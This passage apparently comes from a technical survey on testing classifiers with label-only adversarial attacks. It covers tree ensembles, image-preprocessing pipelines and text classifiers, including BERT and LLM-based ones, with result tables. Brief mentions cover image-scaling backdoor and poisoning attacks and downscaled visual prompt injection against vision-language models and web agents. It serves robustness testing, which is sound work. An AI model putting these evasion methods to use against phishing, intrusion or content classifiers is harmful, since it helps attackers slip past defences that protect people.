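In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) tested HopSkipJump on models that detect phishing addresses and malicious network traffic. They compared it with two attacks that use the models' scores. ZOO estimates a gradient by slightly changing one feature at a time, and Square Attack makes larger random changes to the input and keeps those that bring it closer to a wrong label.

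Their robustness index is the classifier's average accuracy as the L-infinity limit rises from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations of a feature. A low index means the attack did well. The table shows the results for XGBoost.

| Data | Features | Accuracy without attack | ZOO | HopSkipJump | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NF-ToN-IoT | 10 | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.516 | 0.460 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 43 | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 |
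| Phishing addresses | 48 | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 |
| HIKARI-2021 | 83 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.894 | 0.438 |

ZOO hardly affected three of the four models. It measures the score around an input that usually lies inside a box, where a small change to one feature doesn't change the score. Running it for ten times as many steps on the phishing data made no difference. HopSkipJump avoids this problem by probing at the boundary, where the label always changes in some direction.

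A tester who ran only ZOO would wrongly conclude that XGBoost was very robust. Designers can also mistake resistance to one kind of attack for general robustness. *SHIELD-IDS* (2026), a proposed intrusion detector, adds XGBoost and LightGBM to a group of other models partly because gradient-based attack directions are largely uninformative on trees, but that is no reason to expect protection from an attacker who uses only labels.

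HopSkipJump was weaker than Square Attack on all four datasets, but it ran for only 8 rounds with 20 probes each, whereas its first round alone usually has 100. Rajhans and Khawarev also tested it on 120 inputs instead of 300. They suggest that it does worse when there are more features. This fits the lowest and highest rows of the table but not the two middle rows, where HopSkipJump did better with 48 features than with 43.

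Results on random forests varied by dataset. On the phishing data, HopSkipJump and Square Attack were almost equal, with indices of 0.805 and 0.793. On UNSW-NB15, Square Attack did much better, with 0.184 against HopSkipJump's 0.844, and even ZOO beat HopSkipJump, with 0.806. Rajhans and Khawarev say ZOO was more successful on forests because averaging smooths their boundaries. But a forest's score is still flat inside each box. The forests for these two datasets had trees up to 12 tests deep, compared with 6 for XGBoost, so ZOO's small changes may simply have crossed splits more often.

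### Attacks that read the trees

A tester who has the model file can directly search the boxes into which the trees divide the input space. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, found the exact smallest change to an input that changes its classification by solving a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, describe the L-infinity version, which measures a change by the largest difference in any single feature.

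The program has one yes-or-no variable for each split, a variable for each leaf that shows whether the input reaches it, and one variable for the distance. Its constraints keep these variables consistent. For example, if a feature is below 0.3, it must also be below 0.5, and an input can reach a leaf only if it passes every test on the way there. A final constraint requires the leaf values to add up to a score that gives the wrong label. General-purpose software then minimizes the distance, and if it finishes, no adversarial example is closer than the one it found.

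Zhang and colleagues developed a faster method that usually ends close to this minimum. Their leaf-tuple search describes an input by the list of leaves it reaches, one per tree, and works as follows:

1. Start from an adversarial input and find the nearest point of its box to the original.
2. Identify the trees whose splits prevent that point from moving any closer.
3. For each of those trees, try every other leaf that is compatible with the current leaves of the remaining trees.
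4. Move to the closest resulting box that still has a wrong label, and repeat until none is closer.

In the example with two regions, the search can start in the box where both features exceed 0.5. Switching to another leaf of the tree takes it to the other region, at a distance of 0.60. It can skip the strip between the regions because it compares boxes instead of moving through the input space. On MNIST, the search took about 159 steps and considered about 368 neighbouring boxes at each one. Only one tree changes at each step, so testing all the neighbours takes about as much work as running the full model once.

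The next table compares the methods on boosted trees trained in the usual way with XGBoost. Each entry gives the average L2 distance and the time per input, with every feature scaled from 0 to 1. Diabetes and breast cancer are small medical datasets, ijcnn is a larger dataset with 22 features, and Fashion-MNIST consists of small pictures of clothes.

| Data | Features | Sign-OPT | HopSkipJump | Leaf-tuple search | Exact search | HopSkipJump distance ÷ minimum |
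|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 8 | 0.106, 0.65 s | 0.123, 0.06 s | 0.077, 0.003 s | 0.073, 0.06 s | 1.7 |
| Breast cancer | 10 | 0.310, 0.81 s | 0.370, 0.07 s | 0.283, 0.001 s | 0.280, 0.01 s | 1.3 |
| ijcnn | 22 | 0.051, 0.54 s | 0.052, 0.09 s | 0.044, 0.01 s | 0.043, 2.2 s | 1.2 |
| MNIST | 784 | 1.20, 8.7 s | 1.45, 23.7 s | 0.072, 0.24 s | 0.043, 32.5 s | 34 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 0.870, 9.6 s | 0.581, 2.0 s | 0.073, 0.40 s | 0.049, 49.3 s | 12 |

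The label-only attacks came reasonably close to the minimum with 22 features or fewer, but not with 784. Too few queries can't be the main reason. Zhang and colleagues report that HopSkipJump used between 100 and 632 queries per round. Since that number grows with the square root of the round number, the attack ran for 40 rounds and made about 17,000 queries per image.

The gap on MNIST is smaller in L-infinity but still large. Sign-OPT reached a distance of 0.195 and HopSkipJump 0.117, compared with 0.029 for leaf-tuple search and a true minimum of 0.014. Cube, a score-based attack that makes random changes to a few features at a time, reached 0.056, so access to scores helped, but less than access to the trees themselves.

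The label-only attacks probably change many pixels that don't matter. On MNIST, Sign-OPT stopped at an L1 distance (the sum of all the changes) of 22.8, about 110 times the minimum of 0.207. HopSkipJump's estimate of the boundary's normal is also noisy with so many features, so each step changes hundreds of pixels unrelated to the split it needs to cross.

The comparison isn't entirely equal because leaf-tuple search had 20 starting points and the two label-only attacks had one each. Starting points matter on trees, where *BOSH* found a threefold range of distances. Zhang and colleagues also ran each attack with up to 40 starting points. Using more could reduce the distances, but leaf-tuple search needed only a few to find small changes.

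These errors can also distort comparisons between models. Zhang and colleagues tested boosted trees that had been trained to resist small changes. On MNIST, the true minimum distance rose about 16-fold, from 0.043 to 0.670, while the distance HopSkipJump found rose only from 1.45 to 3.04. A tester with only the HopSkipJump results would think the training had roughly doubled the model's robustness.

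### When exact search is practical

The time an exact search takes depends heavily on the model. On a HIGGS model with 300 trees, it took 52 minutes per input for L-infinity distance, while leaf-tuple search found almost the same distance in 0.036 seconds. When exact search is too slow, a tester can combine leaf-tuple search with a verification method, which computes a distance within which there are no adversarial examples. On MNIST, the two methods together took under 10 seconds per image and bounded the average smallest L-infinity distance between 0.011 and 0.029.

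Exact search is much faster on small ensembles. Cascioli and colleagues used models with 50 trees to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Attacking 10,000 images took about 24 minutes with exact search and 48 minutes with leaf-tuple search. An approximate method called Veritas took less than a minute, but it searches within a fixed L-infinity limit for the input that the model misclassifies most confidently. It therefore shows whether an adversarial example exists within that limit, but not how close the nearest one is.

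Cascioli's team also sped up attacks on many inputs by exploiting the tendency of adversarial examples for the same ensemble to change the same features. On the two datasets they plotted, fewer than 10% of the features changed in more than 5% of the adversarial examples. Their method uses the first few hundred inputs to identify the important features, then holds the others fixed and removes the branches that no longer matter.

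This restricted search found an adversarial example in about 90% of the cases where one existed. A mixed version runs the full search whenever the restricted one fails, so it finds an adversarial example whenever the full search would. On the digit images, it took 4.7 minutes, compared with 24 for the full search. The example it returns may not be the closest one to the original, so a tester who wants the exact minimum distance needs the full search.

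### Getting closer with labels alone

A tester without the model file can still use the box shape. After HopSkipJump or another attack finishes, the tester can go through the features one by one, restoring each to its original value and checking whether the label is still wrong. If it isn't, a binary search finds how close the feature can get to its original value while the label stays wrong.

In the corner example, the first such search moves x₂ from 0.9 to 0.5 and reaches the nearest corner, while HopSkipJump only gets close to it after many rounds. Searching every pixel of a digit image takes about 7,800 queries, ten for each of the 784 pixels, or fewer if many pixels can return directly to their original values.

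Results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is worth trying. Their baseline, a white-box search that moves only one feature at a time, reached an average L2 distance of 0.229 on the MNIST trees. That is twice the distance of the basic version of leaf-tuple search but less than a sixth of HopSkipJump's. A label-only version would have to find the splits by querying, so it might not do as well. A search that changes one feature at a time can also get stuck where two features have to change together.

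A tester may not need an attack algorithm for a small tree with yes-or-no features. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) describes attacks on many small decision trees for three datasets about credit and criminal reoffending. Changing one feature of each input reduced accuracy by at least 60% for every tree but one. A tester who sees only labels can check every such change with one query per feature.

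### Nearest-neighbour, quantized and spiking models

Other models without useful gradients can have boundaries that are easier to attack than those of trees. If a nearest-neighbour classifier has one training example at (0, 0) and another with a different label at (1, 1), its boundary is the diagonal line halfway between them. HopSkipJump did well on this boundary earlier. More training examples add corners, but the flat pieces of the boundary can face in any direction, so a step perpendicular to a piece usually changes many features together.

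A heavily quantized neural network, which stores its numbers with very few bits, can have a similar boundary. In an extreme case, each unit in the first layer outputs only 0 or 1, depending on whether a weighted sum of the inputs exceeds a threshold. The label can then change only where one of those sums crosses its threshold, so the boundary again consists of flat pieces at various angles. If the network also rounds its inputs, the boundary becomes small axis-parallel steps, more like a tree's.

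Spiking networks, whose units send brief pulses instead of continuous values, often choose a label by counting pulses. The counts are whole numbers, so they jump as the input changes, but this alone doesn't determine the shape of the boundary between labels. Some spiking networks convert inputs into random pulses, so the same input can get different labels.

These are inferences from how the models work, and the results on trees are a reason to check them on the actual model. The quickest check is to attack each input from several starting points. If the final distances differ widely, most of the runs have ended much farther from the input than the nearest adversarial example.

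## Testing a model behind image preprocessing

Most image classifiers in use preprocess images before passing them to the network. The system takes a photograph of any size, crops it to a square, shrinks it to the size the network accepts, and often rounds or compresses it too. The attacker controls only the photograph and sees only the final label, so the attack targets the preprocessing and the network together. The perturbation size is the distance between the original and altered photographs as submitted.

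Each of these steps maps many different inputs to the same output. Cropping discards the border. Nearest-neighbour resizing keeps only one pixel from each small block. Bilinear resizing averages four neighbouring pixels, and bicubic resizing averages sixteen. Rounding to 8 bits, which ordinary image files require, leaves 256 levels for each colour value. JPEG compression represents each block of 8 by 8 pixels as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, then rounds the amount of each pattern, rounding the fine ones most heavily.

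Decision-based attacks don't need a gradient from any of these steps, but several of these attacks make small changes to the image and check whether the label flips. If the preprocessing removes a change, the label can't flip.

### How resizing wastes distance

A system that shrinks photographs from 1024 to 224 pixels a side by nearest-neighbour resizing keeps 224²/1024², or 4.8%, of the pixels. HopSkipJump spreads each random probe evenly over all the pixels, so only √0.048, or about 22%, of the probe's length reaches the network.

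The labels still carry information about the kept pixels, but the estimate of the normal direction also includes random values for the other 95%, where the true normal is zero. By the earlier formula, 100 probes give a cosine of 0.0045 between the estimate and the normal, compared with 0.02 for an attack on the 224-pixel image. Every step along the estimate adds noise to the discarded pixels, and this noise counts in full towards the distance. If the final change is spread evenly over the photograph, it is 1024/224, or about 4.6, times as long as the part that affects the label.

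### How rounding erases probes

Chen and colleagues set the length of HopSkipJump's probes to the current distance divided by the number of coordinates, d. At a distance of 10 and with d = 150,528, a probe is 0.000066 long and typically changes each colour value by about 0.00000017 (the probe's length divided by √d). The step between adjacent 8-bit levels is 1/255, or 0.0039, which is about 23,000 times larger.

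If the current point is a valid 8-bit image, every probe therefore rounds back to that image and gets the same label. HopSkipJump subtracts the average answer from each answer before adding up the probes, so every term is zero and the estimate has no direction.

The attack might instead keep fractional values and leave the rounding to the system. A few values will lie almost exactly halfway between two levels, and a probe can change which level they round to. On average, each probe does this to about five of the 150,528 values, always from the same few dozen, so the labels carry no information about the rest.

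The problem gets worse as the attack approaches the original, because the probes shrink with the distance.

### Measuring the loss

Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2023), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, tested these effects on a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. They ran the Boundary Attack, Sign-OPT, HopSkipJump and QEBA, a relative of HopSkipJump that draws its probes from smaller images. They gave each attack 5,000 queries per image and tested it on 1,000 images. The preprocessors included cropping, three kinds of resizing, rounding to 8, 6 or 4 bits, JPEG at three quality levels, and several neural networks that compress or denoise images.

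They also tried several settings for each attack, and the choice mattered a great deal. The table shows the average L2 distance for untargeted HopSkipJump. With no preprocessing, the tuned attack reached 3.6. The "pipeline-aware" versions use the preprocessing, as described below.

| Preprocessing | Standard, default settings | Standard, tuned | Pipeline-aware, default settings | Pipeline-aware, tuned |
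|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop, 256 to 224 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Nearest-neighbour resize, 1024 to 224 | 28.5 | 16.5 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| Rounding to 8 bits | 29.1 | 5.0 | 7.1 | 3.9 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 32.3 | 9.7 | 19.2 | 3.1 |
| JPEG, quality 100 | 5.7 | 3.5 | 28.9 | 2.8 |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 29.6 | 8.9 | 23.7 | 2.3 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 29.2 | 9.2 | 22.2 | 1.5 |

The paper's main claim is that a single preprocessor can make attacks up to seven times less effective. Its example is an increase in distance from 3.7 to 28.5, and 28.5 matches the result for the default settings behind nearest-neighbour resizing. Tuning the attack reduces this to 16.5, which is 4.6 times the distance without preprocessing. Bilinear resizing was harder to attack, and even the tuned attack ended at 25.5, about seven times the distance without preprocessing.

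For 8-bit rounding, most of the loss came from the default settings. Tuning one parameter, γ, reduced the distance from 29.1 to 5.0. In Foolbox, the software that Sitawarin's team used for this attack, γ multiplies the length of the probes. At a distance of 10, their default γ of 10 typically changes each image value by only 0.0000017. A γ of 10,000 changes it by 0.0017, which would round about a quarter of the values in an 8-bit image to a different level. The team found that a γ between 1,000 and 10,000 was almost always better than the default.

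With QEBA, the standard attack never caught up with the pipeline-aware one, even with 50,000 queries, and the distances levelled off after about 10,000. Behind nearest-neighbour resizing, the standard attack's distance was 4.5 to 4.8 times the pipeline-aware attack's at every query budget. This is close to the factor of 4.6 calculated from the pixel count, which suggests that the resizing mostly increased the distance rather than hindering the attack's progress towards the boundary.

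### Comparing photographs of different sizes

The figures for resizing also depend on how one compares a large photograph with a small one. A distance of 16.5 over the 3.1 million values of a 1024-pixel photograph and a distance of 3.6 over the 150,528 values of a 224-pixel photograph both amount to a typical change of 0.0093 per value. The standard attack on the network behind nearest-neighbour resizing therefore added about as much noise per pixel as the attack on the network alone, although its total distance was 4.6 times as large.

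This ambiguity doesn't affect rounding or JPEG compression, because neither changes the image's size. These two kinds of preprocessing increased the tuned attack's distance by up to 2.7 times, but JPEG compression at the highest quality made almost no difference.

### Searching the network's input space

If a tester knows that the system crops or resizes images, the simplest remedy is to attack images of a size that the preprocessing leaves unchanged, so that every query reaches the network as sent. Sitawarin's team call this a bypassing attack. It assumes that the system accepts images of any size.

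The tester then has to convert the result into a change to the original photograph. For a crop, this means putting the original border back. For nearest-neighbour resizing, it means changing only the pixels the system keeps. For resizing by averaging, suppose one pixel of the small image is the average of two pixels in the large one and has to rise by 0.1. Raising one of the two by 0.2 would work, but raising both by 0.1 reduces the L2 distance from 0.2 to about 0.14. Resizing is a linear operation, so a standard formula, the pseudo-inverse, finds the smallest such change for the whole photograph without more queries.

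Bypassing reduced HopSkipJump's result from 16.5 to 3.7 behind nearest-neighbour resizing and from 25.5 to 6.0 behind bilinear resizing. The difference between 6.0 and 3.6 is probably a real effect of the averaging, since the attacker has to change several input pixels to change one pixel in the resized image. Behind nearest-neighbour resizing, even the weakest pipeline-aware attack, Sign-OPT at 5.8, did far better than the strongest standard attack.

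A tester who has already run a standard attack may not need to start again. Restoring the pixels that preprocessing discards to their original values can't change the label. If the attack's change is spread evenly across the image, restoring them would reduce a distance of 16.5 to about 3.6.

Bypassing is less useful when the photograph is only slightly larger than the network's input, because it minimizes the distance in the small image, which isn't quite the distance the tester cares about. In Sitawarin and colleagues' tests of bilinear resizing from 256 to 224 pixels, untargeted HopSkipJump reached a smaller distance when it ignored the resizing (5.1) than with bypassing (6.1). This contradicts their claim that bypassing is always preferable to ignoring the resizing.

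### Working through rounding and compression

Rounding leaves only isolated points for the search to move between, so the tester can't bypass it in this way. Sitawarin's team instead apply the preprocessing to each probe before sending it and measure what remains of the change. If a probe raises a value by 0.003 and rounding makes the rise 0.0039, the estimate uses 0.0039. A smaller rise that rounding removes contributes nothing. The method then uses a smooth approximation of the preprocessing to convert the estimate into a direction for the original photograph. Athalye and colleagues used a similar approximation against masked gradients, but in the Sitawarin method the network itself still supplies only labels.

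Finally, the method looks for an image that is closer to the original but that preprocessing turns into nearly the same result as the adversarial image. It then checks that the model still misclassifies the new image. This step removes changes from the search that weren't necessary for the misclassification.

Tuning the attack helped most under strong compression. At JPEG quality 60, it cut the distance from 9.2 to 1.5, less than half the distance for the same network without JPEG. Compression had apparently made the system easier to fool, probably because rounding can enlarge a change as well as erase it. A tiny change that crosses a rounding threshold moves the value by a full step. A tester who saw only the 9.2 would have concluded that JPEG made the system about two and a half times more robust.

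But the pipeline-aware attack still needed tuning. At its default settings, it reached only 22.2 against JPEG at quality 60, worse than the tuned standard attack.

Real systems often apply several preprocessing steps in a row, and the gains were smaller for these pipelines. With a pipeline that resized from 1024 to 256 pixels, cropped to 224 and rounded to 8 bits, the result for targeted QEBA fell from 122.4 to 97.9. With JPEG at quality 60 instead of rounding, it fell from 283.1 to 153.7. The paper's claim to recover the same effectiveness as an attack on the network alone holds for cropping and nearest-neighbour resizing, but overstates the results for pipelines like these.

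A tester who doesn't know the preprocessing can often infer it by querying the model. This took about 50 queries for common kinds of resizing and an average of 632 when any size from 200 to 800 pixels was possible.

### Adding the preprocessing afterwards

Adversarial examples made by attacking the network alone often fail once they pass through the preprocessing. Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, made adversarial examples with score-based attacks and then compressed them as JPEGs. Only 15% of those from Square Attack kept nearly all of the network's confidence in the wrong label, and 2% or fewer of those from two versions of an attack called SimBA did.

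Gradient attacks are also weaker when they ignore preprocessing. In the mildest of three tests in *Keep It Real* (2025), an attack that ignored a JPEG step reduced accuracy from 70.3% to 65.7%, while one that took gradients through the step reduced it to 8.7%.

Even when an adversarial example only has to be saved as a valid image file, rounding its pixel values can undo the attack. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which introduced Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack, notes that rounding rarely matters for changes of 10% per pixel but can't be ignored for much smaller ones. Its attack rounds at the end and, if necessary, repairs the result one pixel at a time. For black-box attacks, *RoBIC* (2021), a benchmark of classifier robustness, got better results by rounding at every iteration, so that each iteration starts from an image the attacker could submit.

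### Image-scaling attacks

Resizing also allows a different kind of attack. Since a 224-pixel image may depend on under 5% of the pixels in the original photograph, an attacker can replace just those. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) describes the aim as a photograph that looks like one image and shrinks to another. If a picture of a cat shrinks to a picture of a dog, a classifier that outputs "dog" has correctly labelled the image it received, and the fault lies in the resizing. The problem also affects newer systems. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports written instructions that vision-language models could read only after downsampling.

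Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2021), in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, combined this weakness with decision-based attacks. They drew each random probe in the small image and mapped it back to the large one, so that it changed mainly the pixels that affect the small image. They tested the method on photographs of 672 pixels a side, which the system shrank to 224 for a ResNet-50. To compare images of different sizes, they divided the L2 distance by the ratio of the side lengths, here 3. The table gives the results for HopSkipJump on ImageNet.

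| Test | 10,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 1.78 | 0.94 |
| With resizing, standard attack | 1.42 | 0.82 |
| With resizing, scaling-aware attack | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| With median filter and resizing, scaling-aware attack not adapted to the filter | 6.01 | 2.31 |
| With median filter and resizing, scaling-aware attack adapted to the filter | 1.24 | 0.68 |

By this measure, resizing didn't hinder even the standard attack, whereas Sitawarin's team, who used total distance, found that resizing made it much less effective. The two results agree once the distances are on the same scale. Both teams found that an attack that accounts for resizing needs roughly the same total change whatever the photograph's size. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, Gao and colleagues measured scaled distances of 5.26 for the network alone, 1.73 for photographs three times as wide and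 1.03 for photographs five times as wide. Multiplying the last two by 3 and 5 gives total distances of 5.19 and 5.15.

The median filter replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood before resizing, and its designers meant it to stop image-scaling attacks. It slows decision-based attacks because the median ignores extreme values. If three pixels have values 1, 2 and 3, raising the middle pixel also raises the median until both reach 3. Raising that pixel further adds to the distance without affecting the network. To adapt their attack to the filter, Gao's team replaced the median with a weighted average when working out which pixels to change.

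Decision-based attacks got past four of five preprocessing defences. The exception was a filter that replaces each pixel with a randomly chosen neighbour. On average, this gives all the pixels in a neighbourhood equal influence, so an attack gains no particular advantage by changing one rather than another.

Their way of choosing probes works less well for targeted attacks. In Sitawarin's tests with nearest-neighbour resizing, it reduced HopSkipJump's targeted distance only from 153.4 to 112.6, while bypassing reduced it to 33.3. A targeted attack starts from a photograph of something else, so the pixels that resizing discards initially differ greatly from those in the original image. Probes that don't change those pixels probably do little to reduce the difference.

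### Tests on commercial services

Gao's team also attacked Tencent's image-analysis service with 100 ImageNet photographs, making 3,000 queries for each at a cost of $1.18 per photograph. With a limit of 2 on the scaled distance, the ordinary version of HopSkipJump, which ignores the resizing, succeeded on 21.8% of photographs, and a version that exploits the resizing succeeded on 51.7%. A tester who ran only the ordinary version would have missed more than half of the successes.

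In their more recent tests on four commercial services, Liu and colleagues measured distance in L-infinity, which avoids some of the problems with preprocessing. Changing a pixel that preprocessing discards doesn't increase this distance if another pixel has already changed by as much. Their limit of 0.05 is about 13 levels of an 8-bit image, so rounding can't erase a change of that size. Resizing can still blur fine patterns of increases and decreases in pixel values, because neighbouring changes cancel when the system averages them.

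Success still depended on the choice of attack. With the same limit of 0.05, ADBA succeeded on 83% of images against Imagga, 65% against Baidu, 53% against Google and 33% against Tencent, compared with 75% to 100% for DPAttack. These tests didn't separate the preprocessing from the models behind it, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the difference.

### Checking a weak result

When an attack on a whole system ends far from the original photograph, the model may be robust, or the preprocessing may have erased most of the attack's probes. A tester can check for erased probes by recording the labels that HopSkipJump's probes receive. Around a boundary point, roughly half should get the original label. If nearly all the probes in a round get the same label, the preprocessing may be erasing them, and the tester should try longer probes before adding queries.

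A tester who can run the network without its preprocessing can attack it directly and compare the results. Suppose the attack reaches a distance of 3.6 on the network alone and 29 on the full system, with images of the same size. Cropping, rounding and mild compression rarely move the decision boundary that far, so the larger distance is more likely due to wasted queries than to a robust model.

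## Testing classifiers of text, tables and program files

An attack can slightly change any of the numbers that make up a photograph, and the result is still a photograph. Fewer changes are possible in text, tables and program files. There is no valid value halfway between the words "great" and "awful" or between the categories "married" and "divorced". A person's age in a table can't be −3, and a changed program file may no longer run.

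The binary search with which HopSkipJump begins fails on text because there is no meaningful halfway point between two words. Numbering the words doesn't help. If "great" is word 512 in a dictionary and "awful" is word 514, the halfway point is word 513, which may be "bicycle". The random probes fail too, because the smallest possible change to a text is a whole word or character. Embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent words, don't help either, because the attacker can submit only words, and few points between two embeddings correspond to a real word.

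The convergence proofs don't apply here for the same reason. Cheng and colleagues' proof for OPT, for example, requires a distance that changes gradually, but the share of words changed in a ten-word sentence can only rise in steps of 10%.

### What counts as a small change

Most attacks on text replace words with synonyms. *S-GBT* (2026), a paper on proving that text classifiers are robust, permits only texts made by keeping each word or swapping it for one on a list of close synonyms. This restricts changes to a text as a distance limit restricts changes to a photograph. Researchers measure the size of a change by the share of words changed, and often also by a similarity score from a separate language model.

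If each word has 50 permitted synonyms, a 20-word review has about 10³⁴ possible versions, but only 1,000 of them differ from the original by one word and 475,000 by two. A tester can try every one-word change with 1,000 queries. If none flips the label, this proves that no one-word change can, whereas no practical number of queries can rule out small changes to a photograph in the same way.

### A search on one sentence

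Suppose a sentiment classifier adds up the scores of the words in a review and labels the review positive if the total is above 3. The attacker sees only the labels. In "a clever script and truly great acting", "clever" scores 2, "great" scores 3 and the other words score 0. Among synonyms for these words, "smart" and "grand" score 2, "shrewd", "text" and "performing" score 0, and "cunning" scores −1.

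| Query | Text | Hidden total | Label | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a clever script and truly great performing | 5 | Positive | Change another word |
| 2 | a clever text and truly great performing | 5 | Positive | Change another word |
| 3 | a clever text and truly grand performing | 4 | Positive | Change another word |
| 4 | a cunning text and truly grand performing | 1 | Negative | Use as starting point |
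| 5 | a cunning text and truly grand acting | 1 | Negative | Keep "acting" |
| 6 | a cunning script and truly grand acting | 1 | Negative | Keep "script" |
| 7 | a cunning script and truly great acting | 2 | Negative | Keep "great" |
| 8 | a clever script and truly great acting | 5 | Positive | Undo |
| 9 | a smart script and truly great acting | 5 | Positive | Undo |
| 10 | a shrewd script and truly great acting | 3 | Negative | Keep "shrewd" |

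The search starts from a heavily changed text, restores original words as long as the label stays wrong, and then looks for a closer synonym. It ends with one of the seven words changed.

A search that only restores original words can also get stuck. Suppose the random replacements had produced "a bright script and truly grand acting", where "bright" scores 1. The total is 3, so the label is negative, but restoring either original word raises the total to 4 and makes the label positive. The search therefore stops with two words changed. A search that also tries other synonyms can replace "bright" with "shrewd" and then restore "great", leaving only one word changed.

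### The first experiments

Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020) described a search of this kind in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* and believed it was the first for text. *TextDecepter* (2020) had made the same claim four months earlier.

The attack replaces up to 30% of the words at random, restores original words where the text stays misclassified, and finishes with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm keeps a population of about 30 altered texts, mixes words from pairs of them, tries other synonyms, and favours the texts most similar to the original. Against BERT, a widely used language model, the random start changed 20.1% of the words in long film reviews. Restoring words cut this to 6.0%, and the genetic algorithm cut it to 3.1%.

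Maheshwary and colleagues give no query counts, but their method clearly needs many queries. Changing one word can require testing 50 synonyms, so one round on 30 texts can take about 1,500 queries. *TextHacker* (2022) reran the attack with a limit of 2,000 queries and only four synonyms per word. The table compares the two sets of results on BERT. Both studies counted only texts with at most about a quarter of their words changed.

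| Data | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Success rate | Success rate in the rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR, short film reviews | 86.0% | 7.4% | 10.7% | 91% | 65.8% |
| IMDB, long film reviews | 90.0% | 1.1% | 3.1% | 99% | 77.0% |
| Yelp, business reviews | 96.5% | 5.2% | 6.4% | 95% | 57.1% |
| AG News, four topics | 94.2% | 5.8% | 12.2% | 94% | 54.7% |
| Yahoo, ten topics | 79.1% | 8.0% | 4.5% | 90% | 82.0% |

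The rerun changed both the budget and the synonym lists, so it doesn't show which change mattered more. TextHacker's own attack, which tracks the words that have mattered so far, did better on all five, with 63% to 87%.

### Moving through embeddings

Some later attacks bring back a kind of gradient. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *HQA-Attack*, first restore original words, then improve each remaining replacement in three steps:

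1. Try five random synonyms and keep the one that makes the text most similar to the original while the label stays wrong.
2. Take five synonyms of that word and measure how each would change the similarity. Average the directions from the word's embedding to theirs, counting directions that reduce the similarity in reverse.
3. Choose the real synonym that lies closest to the resulting direction and keeps the label wrong.

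The second step weights each direction by its change in similarity, divided by the sum of the absolute values of all the changes. If one synonym raises the similarity by 0.04 and another lowers it by 0.02, their weights are 2/3 and −1/3. This step needs no queries, because the attacker computes the similarity without the classifier. The attack uses labels only to rule out words, whereas HopSkipJump uses them to estimate the boundary's orientation.

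LeapAttack, an earlier method, is closer to HopSkipJump. It moves the text towards the boundary, estimates a gradient there and looks for real words that fit. In *HQA-Attack*'s tests on BERT with 1,000 queries, LeapAttack changed 14.6% of the words in MR reviews, Maheshwary's genetic search changed 14.5% and HQA-Attack changed 11.1%. LeapAttack did clearly better than the genetic search when limited to 100 queries, changing 17.0% of the words compared with 27.2% in *LBA*'s tests (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026).

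The guarantees for smooth boundaries do not apply to any of these methods. LBA draws random word changes and favours positions that have flipped the label before. Its paper cites a convergence theorem for this sampling method, but the theorem describes what happens as sampling continues indefinitely, so it gives little assurance about results after 100 queries. The argument that two classifiers with identical labels get identical attacks still applies, because it does not depend on numbers or distances.

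### Why success rates differ so much

LBA's own attack reached a 93.6% success rate on MR reviews with 100 queries, changing 12.4% of the words. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reached only 47.5% on the same data, with the same type of model and query budget, but changed 5.9% of the words.

PivotAttack starts from the original text instead of a heavily changed one. It looks for a small group of words that keep the label from changing. To test a group, it leaves those words fixed, alters the rest at random and counts how often the label stays the same. It then replaces words in that group. This saves queries, but the starting point doesn't explain the gap in success rates. LeapAttack succeeded on 93.6% of reviews in LBA's tests and 37.6% in PivotAttack's, again with 100 queries. LBA had no fixed limit on the number of words changed, while Liang and colleagues rejected texts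 with too many changes.

Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *OASIS*, set even stricter limits, allowing at most 10% of words to change and requiring a similarity of at least 0.9. The first limit rules out any change to a text of fewer than ten words, including the invented review above. With 1,000 queries against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, HQA-Attack succeeded on 32.5% of AG News texts and 73.9% of Yelp reviews.

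Their main finding is that different attacks succeed on different texts. Running HQA-Attack, then two other attacks on the texts where it failed, raised these rates to 36.8% and 75.1% within the same total budget. The gain was larger on an older network, from 36.5% to 52.3% on short film reviews. However, one comparison looks wrong. HQA-Attack alone succeeded on 55.8% of Yahoo questions, but another chain that began with it succeeded on 49.5%. Trying more attacks after a failure can't lower the success rate, so the settings presumably differed.

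### Classifiers built from language models

A general language model can classify text either by following an instruction (zero-shot use) or after further training on labelled examples (fine-tuning). The table shows PivotAttack's success rates with 100 queries.

| Data | BERT | Gemma 3, zero-shot | Qwen2.5, zero-shot | Qwen2.5, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 9.7% | 39.8% | 16.1% | 3.9% |
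| Amazon product reviews | 15.5% | 34.9% | 21.8% | 6.5% |
| MR | 47.5% | 62.2% | 44.1% | 32.1% |
| SST-2, film review sentences | 30.6% | 54.6% | 52.6% | 29.6% |
| Yahoo | 39.7% | 88.7% | 93.5% | 46.2% |

Fine-tuning made Qwen2.5 harder to fool on every dataset. All eight attacks in the comparison succeeded on over 80% of Yahoo questions against the zero-shot model, so its choices among the ten topics were probably easy to change.

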